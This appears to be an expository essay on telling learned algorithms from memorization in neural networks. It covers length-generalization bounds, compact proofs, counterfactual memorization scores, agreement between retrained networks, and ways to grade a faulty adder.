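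Chen and colleagues found bounds for one-layer C-RASP and for some two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that two-layer programs in general have no computable bound. They translated polynomial equations into C-RASP programs that accept some string only if the equation has a whole-number solution, and no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has one. The result also holds for idealized transformers whose precision increases with the length of the input. Real transformers run at fixed precision, for which Yang and colleagues give the exponential bound in the table. In the worst case, training needs at least one string of exponential length.

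*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) adds that the number of examples needed is also exponential in the size of the shortest program, for one-layer C-RASP and for the fragment that matches fixed-precision transformers. This is an exponential improvement on the earlier bound. None of these results covers gradient-based training, the gradual adjustment of weights by which networks actually learn. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* leaves bounds for it to future work.

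He and Wu's N_teach is based on the same idea as these bounds. If only finitely many rules are possible, any two different rules will give different outputs on some input of limited length. The bounds on how large that limit can be range from two symbols to lengths that nobody could use in training.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

Another approach is to prove something about one trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that must output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

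The networks all work in much the same way. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for every step up in value, then copies the number that gets the most. A proof can use this description to establish a guaranteed minimum accuracy without checking every input. The proof assumes the most harmful possible values for whatever the description leaves out, then calculates how many answers must still be right.

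| Proof | Proven accuracy (average) | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Splits the network into three paths and checks each one | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Uses more of the description | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement in handling the errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses them to derive a limit for all other inputs. It takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs guarantee much less for the same networks, in one case an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Their descriptions of the networks leave small irregularities unexplained. These mostly cancel out or do no harm, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding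 up in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to the method.

For four numbers, a computer can run every input, so the proofs aren't needed. They would be useful for larger sets of inputs. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of inputs by about 69 billion. The second proof would need only about six times as much computation, based on the growth rate that Gross and colleagues give, though the accuracy it could guarantee might fall.

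The proofs concern accuracy on all inputs, including any that the network was trained on. To get from there to coverage, assume the worst, that every error falls on an untrained input. If the proven accuracy is b, and a share s of the domain was in the training set, then with all inputs weighted equally

coverage ≥ 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − s).

If a network is proven to answer at least 95.31% of all inputs correctly and was trained on 30% of them, it must answer at least 93.3% of the untrained inputs correctly. A proven accuracy of 30% would guarantee nothing about the untrained inputs, because a lookup table of the training set could reach it.

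In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared several methods of explaining networks and judged compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation. They also described a case in which two research groups analysed the same model and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both accounts appeared valid. A proof could help decide between such accounts, since Gross and colleagues found signs that a more faithful description gives a higher guaranteed accuracy for a proof of similar length.

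### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Proofs of this kind are still limited to very small networks. A weaker aim is to predict from a network's internals which rule it will follow on unfamiliar inputs, without a guarantee. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

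- **Equal count** accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening brackets.
- **Nesting** also requires that every closing bracket match an earlier opening one.

The equal-count and nesting rules both accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings like that. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings they were trained on, and most followed one of the two rules fairly consistently on the unfamiliar ones.

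Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention only on familiar strings. In some networks, one attention head, a part of the attention mechanism, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Attention patterns also predicted the rule for networks that Li and colleagues had not used to find the connection. They found a similar link in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions.

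The heads that predicted a network would follow the nesting rule often didn't help it apply the rule. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by spreading attention evenly over each string. This lowered accuracy under the nesting rule in networks with one type of head, but raised it in networks with the other, much more common type. In the question-forming models, disabling the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

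The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly related. A researcher who tested a head's importance on familiar strings alone could therefore easily misjudge what it does on unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for inferring coverage from a mechanism found within the training range.

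A third, smaller group of networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the strings that belong in the "reject" class. These networks are a natural example of something like quus, with one rule inside the training range and another outside it. All of them had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

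The method needs many similar networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known, so that a researcher can learn which patterns predict which rule. Knowing the candidate rules in advance also helps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition may hold for larger models used in practice.

### Descriptions that fit only the familiar inputs

Researchers usually simplify a network before describing its mechanism. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on inputs outside the training range. The team trained transformers on bracket strings and on completing computer code, then simplified the networks' internal activity by keeping only its main directions of variation or by sorting it into clusters. The simplified versions matched the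 originals well on familiar inputs, but less well on held-out inputs that differed systematically from the training data.

Some networks generalized even though their simplified versions did not, and some simplified versions generalized better than the networks they were supposed to describe. The second case is more worrying for predicting which untested inputs a network will handle correctly, because a researcher who studied the simplified version would think the network had learned a more general rule than it had.

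*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one reason a simplified description of a network can mislead. The researchers trained a small network to compute two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. When they kept only the two main directions of the network's activity, they could recover the easy property perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four directions. If the easy property is enough for most familiar inputs, a description that drops the hard one will look accurate until someone tries an input where the hard one matters.

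Palumbo and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a valid interpretation. The interpretation must agree with the network at each step, with high probability, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. They consider requiring agreement on every input too strict in practice. A valid interpretation is therefore not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside that distribution. This matters a great deal for addition of numbers of any length, but little for the modular-addition network, because its domain is small and finite.

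*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that an interpretation should predict what the network will do under new conditions, so that researchers can test the prediction. Its example is gender in machine translation. One interpretation is that the system responds to gender directly, and another is that it uses a person's profession as a stand-in. Researchers can reproduce both findings on familiar sentences, where gender and profession tend to go together, but a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish between them.

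## What the network would have answered had the input been left out of training

A network that trained on all 12,769 modular-addition pairs has no untrained inputs, so its coverage is undefined.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, mostly with all 529 possible pairs in the training set. The weights of each of the 512 internal units settled into a cosine wave of a single frequency, and together the units used all 11 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had found the same kind of wave-based mechanism in a network trained on 30% of its pairs. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) also reports that networks that grok modular addition and networks that learn it steadily end up with the same features. If correct answers on untrained inputs are the test, the network trained on 30% of its pairs would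 count as having learned addition, but the test could not be applied to a network trained on every pair, even if both work in the same way.

The fully trained network's weights can't show what it would have output for (100, 50) had that pair been left out of training, but training new networks without the pair can. They would almost certainly output 37, since networks trained on far fewer pairs fill in the rest of the table correctly. A complete lookup table that loses its entry for (100, 50) falls back on 0 instead. Removing and testing each pair in turn shows that the table is right only on the 113 pairs whose correct answer is 0, or 0.9% of the domain. Retraining can therefore distinguish a complete table from a network that learned addition, although both give the right answer to every pair.

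### The same weights with different histories

Coverage depends on the training set as well as the network, so two networks with identical weights can have different coverage. Suppose a network is right on 3,830 pairs and wrong on all the others. If it trained on exactly those 3,830 pairs, its coverage is 0. If another network reached the same weights after training on only 1,915 of them, it is also right on 1,915 of its 10,854 untrained pairs, so its coverage is 17.6%.

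Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to almost the same weights. This is possible because each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. An exact match seems unrealistic. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes earlier work in which small rounding errors grew during training and made precise copying infeasible. Thudi and colleagues, who were studying how to remove a person's data from a trained model, concluded that one can't tell from the weights alone whether a model has learned from a particular example, and that one has to look at the procedure that produced them.

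If two networks are identical, either both can add or neither can. But whether a network learned to add depends partly on its history, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a burn from a lamp looks exactly the same. Two networks can have the same ability even if one generalized to the answers and the other was trained on them. It seems best to judge what a network can do by its weights, and to treat the training data's coverage as evidence of how it came to do it.

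For many purposes, a network's training history doesn't matter. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that people care about what a model produces, not whose data it trained on. It cites an image model that produced pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob although its training data contained none. Similarly, anyone who just needs sums modulo 113 can use the fully trained network. Training history matters to someone who wants to know whether the same kind of training would work on a table nobody has filled in yet.

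### A score for each example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by what happens when an example is missing from training. For a training set S that contains the input x with its answer y, the score is

mem(x) = P( h(x) = y | h trained on S ) − P( h(x) = y | h trained on S without x ).

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A score of 1 means networks get x right only if they trained on it. A score of 0 means including x in training made no difference to how often they get it right.

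Measuring this directly takes too much computation. Results vary from run to run, so every example would need its own set of retrained networks, which means millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then in some networks' training sets and missing from others', so the same few thousand networks provide a score for every example. This score measures something slightly different, because many other examples are missing too. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the method to text.

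Suppose ten networks learn English plurals, each from a random half of a long list of nouns. The table gives made-up results for four of the nouns. Each noun was in the training data of five networks.

| Noun and plural | Right after training with it | Right after training without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| book, books | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| wolf, wolves | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |
| child, children | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
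| corrigendum, corrigenda | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

"Book" scores 0 because the networks have learned the rule, but "corrigendum" also scores 0 because they never learned that word. A low score therefore indicates a general rule only if accuracy is high when the example is left out of training.

If every network trains on the same share of the data, the average accuracy in the third column over the whole list is the expected coverage of a network trained this way, with all nouns weighted equally. For these four nouns, this average is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

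### What the retrained networks remembered

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph set. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet images had scores of 0.3 or more. Memorization played a much smaller role for the digits, which vary less.

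Many of the memorized images were mislabelled or odd, but others were useful. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly affected accuracy on one particular test image, usually one that looked similar. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. This is a problem for the coverage view, because a network can get an untrained input right by memorizing a single similar example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations.

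Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all the images, then retrained only its final layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 images with scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already been trained on the images left out of the subsets, so a fair test has to leave an input out of all of training.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. They measured the share of a document's tokens (words or parts of words) that each model predicted correctly. A document's score was the average accuracy of the models trained on it minus that of the models trained without it. Unusual documents scored highest. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, for example, while a formulaic report on stock options scored 0.04.

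### Near-copies

The stock-options report scored low because the collection contained many nearly identical reports, so models trained without it had still seen most of its text. Among news documents with near-copies, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of copies and the score.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this by deliberately adding near-copies. They further trained 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. Training on a record improved the model's predictions of that record by 1.41 on average if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-copies. The lower score was misleading as a measure of memorization, because the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far more closely, scoring 0.36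 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

The same mistake can occur with sums. If someone deletes (100, 50) from a complete lookup table that tries each pair in both orders, the table still returns 37 from the entry for (50, 100). Removing one pair at a time therefore leaves it right on all 12,656 pairs of two different numbers, more than 99% of the domain, so it appears able to add. Removing a random 70% of the pairs at once shows that it can't, because it gets only about 30% of the missing ones right. As with structured hold-outs, the result depends on which other pairs are missing.

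### Recent work on language models

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may reproduce a text without having memorized it. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000, for example, whether or not that sequence was in their training data. The researchers trained models on strings from artificial languages and compared several measures of memorization. As the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, the models reproduced more of the strings accurately, so a measure based on reproduction alone showed more memorization. The counterfactual measure showed less, because models that hadn't seen a string had learned the language well enough to predict it.

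Ghosh and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which counts a string as memorized only if the model's error on it is lower than the lowest error a model trained without it reaches at any point in training. Suppose a model's error on a string is 0.5, and a model trained without the string has an error of 0.6 now but reaches 0.4 later. The string counts as memorized under the counterfactual measure, which compares 0.5 with 0.6, but not under the stricter one, which compares 0.5 with 0.4.

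Grokking suggests a problem with looking ahead like this. At epoch 5,000, the modular-addition network has memorized its training pairs, and networks trained without (100, 50) would mostly get that pair wrong, though much later they would get it right. If we applied the stricter rule to accuracy, that later success would mean the network had not memorized the pair at epoch 5,000, which seems wrong.

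Retraining large models hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers have looked for designs that need less compute. *TRAP* (2026) uses two models trained on opposite halves of the data, so each example is left out of exactly one model's training. The difference between the two models gives the right score on average but is noisy for any single example.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with extra passages, including randomly chosen questions from standard tests, each inserted a random number of times. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on that question in three of the tests. But the models had learned answers without getting better at the task, since accuracy on other questions from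 the same tests barely improved, and on one test it fell.

### Whether retrained networks agree

The tests so far require knowing the right answers. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) asked whether networks trained on the same data agree on new images. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and trained 20 networks on each of three versions: one with the correct labels, one with random labels, and one with random pixels in place of the photographs. Within each version, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

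In all three versions, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training examples. On new images, the networks trained with correct labels still mostly agreed. Those trained with random labels became more confident as training went on but disagreed more. They would have agreed if they had all copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. But they disagreed less than they would have if each network's most confident prediction had been random, so they weren't entirely independent. With random pixels, disagreement was close to the level expected from random predictions.

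Agreement between networks might therefore serve as a sign of a general rule when nobody knows the right answers, and there is some evidence for this. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, noticed that two networks trained on separate data agree about as often as each is right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this is roughly true even when both networks train on the same data. The match isn't guaranteed, since two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

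Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group, which roughly means that answers given by 80% of the networks are right 80% of the time. For example, suppose 80% of the networks label each photograph in a set "cat" and the other 20% label it "dog". Two networks chosen at random disagree on a photograph with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If 80% of the photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, a network chosen at random is also wrong with probability 0.32.

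Networks can agree on wrong answers. Two lookup tables built from the same 3,830 pairs both return 0 for every held-out pair, so they agree on all 8,939 and are wrong on about 99% of them. Networks that all output "childs" instead of "children" also agree on a wrong answer. Agreement suggests that training produces the same function each time, but that function may not be the target.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) adds that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the right answers, which the method was meant to do without. Disagreement is more reliable as a warning than as an estimate. Two networks that give different answers to the same input can't both be right, so if they differ on 30% of inputs, their average error must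 be at least 15%.

### Coverage as a property of the training procedure

Researchers can't find out how a particular network would have turned out without (100, 50). They can only train others the same way with pairs left out and average the results, and the average may not describe any of them. If half of the retrained networks get every missing pair right and the other half get none right, average accuracy is 50%, but no single network has that accuracy. The ten networks that added 100-digit numbers so unevenly show that differences this large are possible.

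Accuracy on withheld inputs, averaged over retrained networks, measures how well a training procedure works with a particular set of data. It can support the claim that this kind of training produces networks that do modular addition after seeing 30% of the table, which is useful to anyone planning to train another network. But it doesn't establish whether a given network adds. A network with weights written by hand could add perfectly, even though there would be no training to repeat and so no such average to measure.

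## How to grade a procedure that is right on only some inputs

An adder for numbers of up to ten digits might have a single fault. It loses a carry when the carry reaches a third column in a row whose digits sum to nine. For 9,999,999,999 + 1, the units sum to 10, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The tens and the hundreds each come to 9 + 0 + 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1 both times. The thousands column is the third in a row whose digits sum to nine, so the adder loses the carry there and writes 9. Its answer is 9,999,999,000 instead of 10,000,000,000.

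### How often the fault matters

*Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration* (2026), which studies carrying as a random process, distinguishes between generating a carry, passing one on and stopping one. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and generate a carry, 10 sum to nine and pass on any carry that arrives, and 45 sum to eight or less and stop it.

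The adder goes wrong when three nines follow a column that generates a carry. The chance of this at a given place is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00045. The carry can start in any of the seven columns on the right, because three more columns must follow it, so the total is

7 × 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.00315, or about 0.3%.

(This counts a few sums twice, because the fault can occur in two places at once, but the correction is only about one in a million.)

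The adder always gets 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong, because the carry starts in the units column and has to pass through nine 9s. It also fails on any two numbers that add up to 10,000,000,000 and don't end in 0, because their units digits sum to ten and the digits in every other column sum to nine.

Real networks have had similar faults. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. It did well on sums like 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column that adds up to nine, but badly on sums like 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The network writes its answer from left to right, and for a digit in the middle it uses only that column and the two to its right, so it can't follow a longer chain. If it lost every carry that passes through two or more such columns, it would get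 3 × 0.45 × 0.01, or 1.35%, of random five-digit sums wrong.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) also found that mistakes depended on carrying. When its models moved on to 20-digit sums, almost all their failures involved at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that language models also commonly add numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places to the side.

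### Five grades for the same adder

The ten-digit adder gets very different results depending on how we grade it.

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, with all pairs weighted equally | 99.7% |
| Accuracy on the worst input | 0% |
| Accuracy by class of input | 100% on most classes, 0% on long carries |
| Pass mark | Passes at 99%, fails at 99.9% |
| Longest numbers it always adds correctly | Three digits |

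Average accuracy is in effect the adder's coverage, since no realistic training set could contain more than a tiny share of the 10²⁰ pairs. Success counts for more on inputs that are common under the chosen weighting, which suits the view that correct answers make a procedure an algorithm. But average accuracy doesn't reflect how much damage an error does. Suppose someone uses the adder to count up from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The count reaches 9,999, drops back to 9,000 and repeats the same thousand numbers forever. From then on, only one addition in 1,000 is wrong, a lower error rate than on random sums, so the adder would score 99.9% even on a test that matched this pattern of use.

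Grading by the worst input matches the ordinary idea of an algorithm as a method without exceptions. It is the right grade for someone who can't tolerate a single mistake or who expects an opponent to choose the inputs. But it gives the same 0% to this adder and to a lookup table that is wrong on nearly everything.

We can learn more about what has gone wrong from the accuracy on each class of sums. The next table groups the sums by the longest run of nines that any carry passes through.

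| Longest run of nines | Share of random sums | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No carry at all | 0.25% | 100% |
| None | 64.6% | 100% |
| One | 31.6% | 100% |
| Two | 3.3% | 100% |
| Three or more | 0.31% | 0% |

Failure on a whole class of inputs shows a pattern, whereas a single wrong answer might be an accident. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a model's consistent behaviour over groups of similar inputs, which it calls slices, and treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Grading by class suits people who think the mechanism matters, because the most informative classes usually come from knowing how the procedure works. Sorting the sums by their last digit, for example, would give about 99.7% accuracy in each group and would not show which kinds of sums fail.

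A summary score also depends on how we divide the inputs into classes. The adder is right on four of the five classes, which gives 80% if each class counts equally. If we split the last class into a separate class for each run length from three to nine, the adder is right on four classes out of eleven, or 36%.

A pass mark turns a score into a yes or no, so it ignores differences between scores on the same side of the mark. The adder easily passes the 90% mark that Delétang and colleagues used. Since somebody has to choose the mark, this grade fits most naturally with the view that coverage depends on who sets the test. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sets a mark for each question, and counts the question as within a model's capability if the model is likely enough to answer it correctly. That makes sense for language models, which may answer the same question differently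 each time. It changes nothing for the adder, because its chance of getting any given sum right is either 0 or 1.

The last grade is the size of the largest region without errors. It gives credit for complete reliability on part of the inputs, and it lets us keep the strict idea of an algorithm by limiting the claim to that region. The adder, for example, correctly adds any two numbers below 1,000. But these make up only a million of the 10²⁰ pairs, which seems harsh for a machine that is right 99.7% of the time. We could instead define the region as all sums in which no carry passes through more than two nines, which includes every sum the adder gets right, but someone has to understand the fault to find that description. And if any set of inputs can count as a region, however irregular, the largest one is always the set of inputs the procedure gets right, so the grade is the average accuracy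 again.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a tester tries n random sums and finds no mistakes. If the adder's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the error rate were higher than that, a clean result would turn up less than one time in twenty. So the tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

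If a network correctly adds 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of numbers without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million correct sums. Random testing can't realistically establish that there are no errors, because with 10²⁰ possible pairs, lowering the bound below one wrong pair would take more trials than there are pairs.

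The rule doesn't predict the results of the next test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticize the use of 3 as an upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If the error rate is exactly 0.3%, another 1,000 sums will contain three errors on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

It also assumes that the tester didn't choose the network for its score on the same test. Out of 100 networks that each have an error rate of 0.3%, about five will get 1,000 random sums right. A tester who keeps those five has learned very little about them from their perfect scores, and should test them again on new sums.

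Most importantly, the bound holds only for the test's weighting of inputs. If a user's habits make no sum more than ten times as likely as it was in the test, the user's error rate is at most ten times as high, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. But a user who enters only 9,999,999,999 + 1 makes that sum 10²⁰ times as likely as in a uniform test, so the bound no longer limits the error rate. This user would learn more from testing ten sums with long carries than 1,000 random ones.

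### Success in enough cases

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. The simplest definition is that an object is fragile if it would break when dropped. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that no single statement of this form will do, even if it specifies the height of the drop and the hardness of the floor. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile but would shatter if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle. A crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one kind of fall. Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a statement about what would happen in a given case is either true or false.

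They propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a "suitable proportion" of the relevant cases. On this account, the adder has a disposition to give the sum of two numbers even though it fails on some of them, and an adder that could follow carries through three nines would have that disposition to a higher degree. This seems to describe the adder better than simply saying that it does not add.

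It is hard to choose which cases to count and what proportion of them is enough. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A fragile glass might break in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. But if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, the glass is safe in a cupboard in most cases and breaks in perhaps less than 1%, so no single proportion fits both. Vetter prefers to leave the trigger out of the definition and use a low proportion for every disposition. That may work for fragility, but it would be a poor standard for addition, because a lookup table that is right on 0.9% of pairs might then count as adding.

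Addition without a length limit has no natural proportion to use, because no weighting can give every whole number the same positive chance. We therefore have to stop at some length. If we extend the faulty adder to longer numbers without changing the fault, it gets 0.3% of ten-digit sums wrong, about 36% of 1,000-digit sums and about 99% of 10,000-digit sums, because longer numbers have more places where a long run of nines can occur.

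Vetter also asks how finely to divide the cases. The faulty adder can be compared with one whose errors are random, with a 0.3% chance on every sum. If each case is a pair of numbers, the random adder isn't certain to succeed in any of them, so on a strict reading it has no disposition to add. Vetter therefore counts each complete possible situation as a separate case, including how the chance event turns out. The random adder then succeeds in 99.7% of cases, which seems right. But the two adders now get the same grade, despite an important practical difference. Running the random adder three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate to about 3 in 100,000, but this doesn't help the faulty adder, which repeats the same wrong answers.

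### Success when a model tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also define capability by reliable success, but they count only outputs that are attempts at the task. Suppose a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct but is no evidence that it can add. By their definition, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

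Harding and Sharadin offer a test for this in which a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the output, while a mere rewording should not. A model told to output 57 fails because it still answers 57 when the number changes. The same reasoning excludes memorized answers. But they allow that a model that repeats stored answers may have an ability specific to a setting where no new questions arise.

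They don't set one level of reliability for all capabilities. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be concerning. For addition, we would normally want much more reliability.

The faulty adder passes the test for trying to add, even on inputs where its answer is wrong. Changing 9,999,999,999 + 1 to 9,999,999,999 + 2 raises its output by 1, from 9,999,999,000 to 9,999,999,001, and swapping the two numbers makes no difference. So its mistakes are failed attempts at addition, and whether it can add depends on how much reliability we require.

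The adder's outputs can also be explained as "adding, but dropping any carry at the third nine". This predicts every answer, including the wrong ones, while "adding" predicts only 99.7% of them. If the best explanation is the one that predicts the most, the adder never tries to add, and it has a perfect capability for a task nobody intended. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone can't always show which explanation is best, and suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model. But looking inside the adder would only confirm that it drops these carries, which, as with Kripke's Smith, is a mistake only if the target is addition.

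### Turning 90% into 100%

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs is enough to get the right answer on all of them. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to do this without looking inside the program. Take a program P that is supposed to multiply by 5 modulo 113. It is right on 102 of the 113 inputs, or about 90%, and it always gets 100 wrong. We can still use it to find 5 × 100:

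1. Choose a random number r from 0 to 112, say 40.
2. Run P on 100 + r and on r. Modulo 113, these inputs are 27 and 40, and P returns 22 and 87.
3. Subtract the second output from the first. 22 − 87 is −65, which is 48 modulo 113. This is the right answer, since 500 leaves a remainder of 48.
4. Repeat with new values of r and take the most common result.

The method works because 5(x + r) − 5r = 5x for every r. Since r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 112, whatever x is. Each run of P therefore has at most a 10% chance of landing on a bad input. The chance that at least one of the two runs does so is at most 20%, so a single round is right at least 80% of the time. With 21 rounds, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, and with 51 rounds, less than once in a million. In an example this small, we could use all 113 values of r. At most 22 of them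 can involve a bad input, so at least 91 give the right answer and the majority is always right.

It does not matter which inputs P gets wrong, or whether it gets them wrong every time. This method replaces the hard question with pairs of random ones, whereas repeating the same question would not help with 100.

The user has to know that P is right often enough. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how to check this without a list of correct answers. One test picks random numbers x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). A program that always outputs 0 would pass, as would one that multiplies by 6, so the tester specifies the target with a second test, which checks that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 5. Together, these tests can establish with high probability that P is right on most inputs.

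Functions that allow this kind of correction are called random self-reducible. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it to show that certain codes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. The paper also describes software that searches for new reductions. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) uses the idea to protect devices from physical attack.

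For such functions, average accuracy and worst-case accuracy are much closer than they look. A program that is right on 90% of inputs, with its correct answers spread evenly, contains enough information to give the right answer on every input, and it would be odd to say it has learned only nine tenths of multiplication by 5. This is a reason not to treat all shortfalls in accuracy as equally serious.

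But the correction is a separate procedure, and it supplies part of the answer. P still gets 100 wrong without it, so P's coverage hasn't changed. Whoever wrote the corrector knew that the target satisfies f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), and that identity is most of what there is to know about multiplying by a constant. The corrector can even help a lookup table that stores only 34 of the 113 products. If it skips any round that needs a missing entry, each nonzero x has about ten usable values of r on average, and all of them give the right answer. The table then scores at or close to 100%, much as it did with the filter that Janati and colleagues studied.

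The most obvious way for a corrector to cheat is to compute the function itself. To prevent this, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld require the corrector to be "different" from the program, as Warmbrand explains. They ensure this by requiring that the corrector's own work take less time than computing the function directly. The corrector for multiplication only adds and subtracts, so it can't be doing the multiplication itself.

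This requirement rules out a similar repair of the ten-digit adder, in which we add random numbers to both inputs, run the adder on the results and then subtract the random numbers. Anyone who can do that last step reliably can already add, since a + b is the same as a − (0 − b). Using the faulty adder for the last step doesn't help either, because when the answer should be 10,000,000,000, the last addition almost always has a long run of nines.

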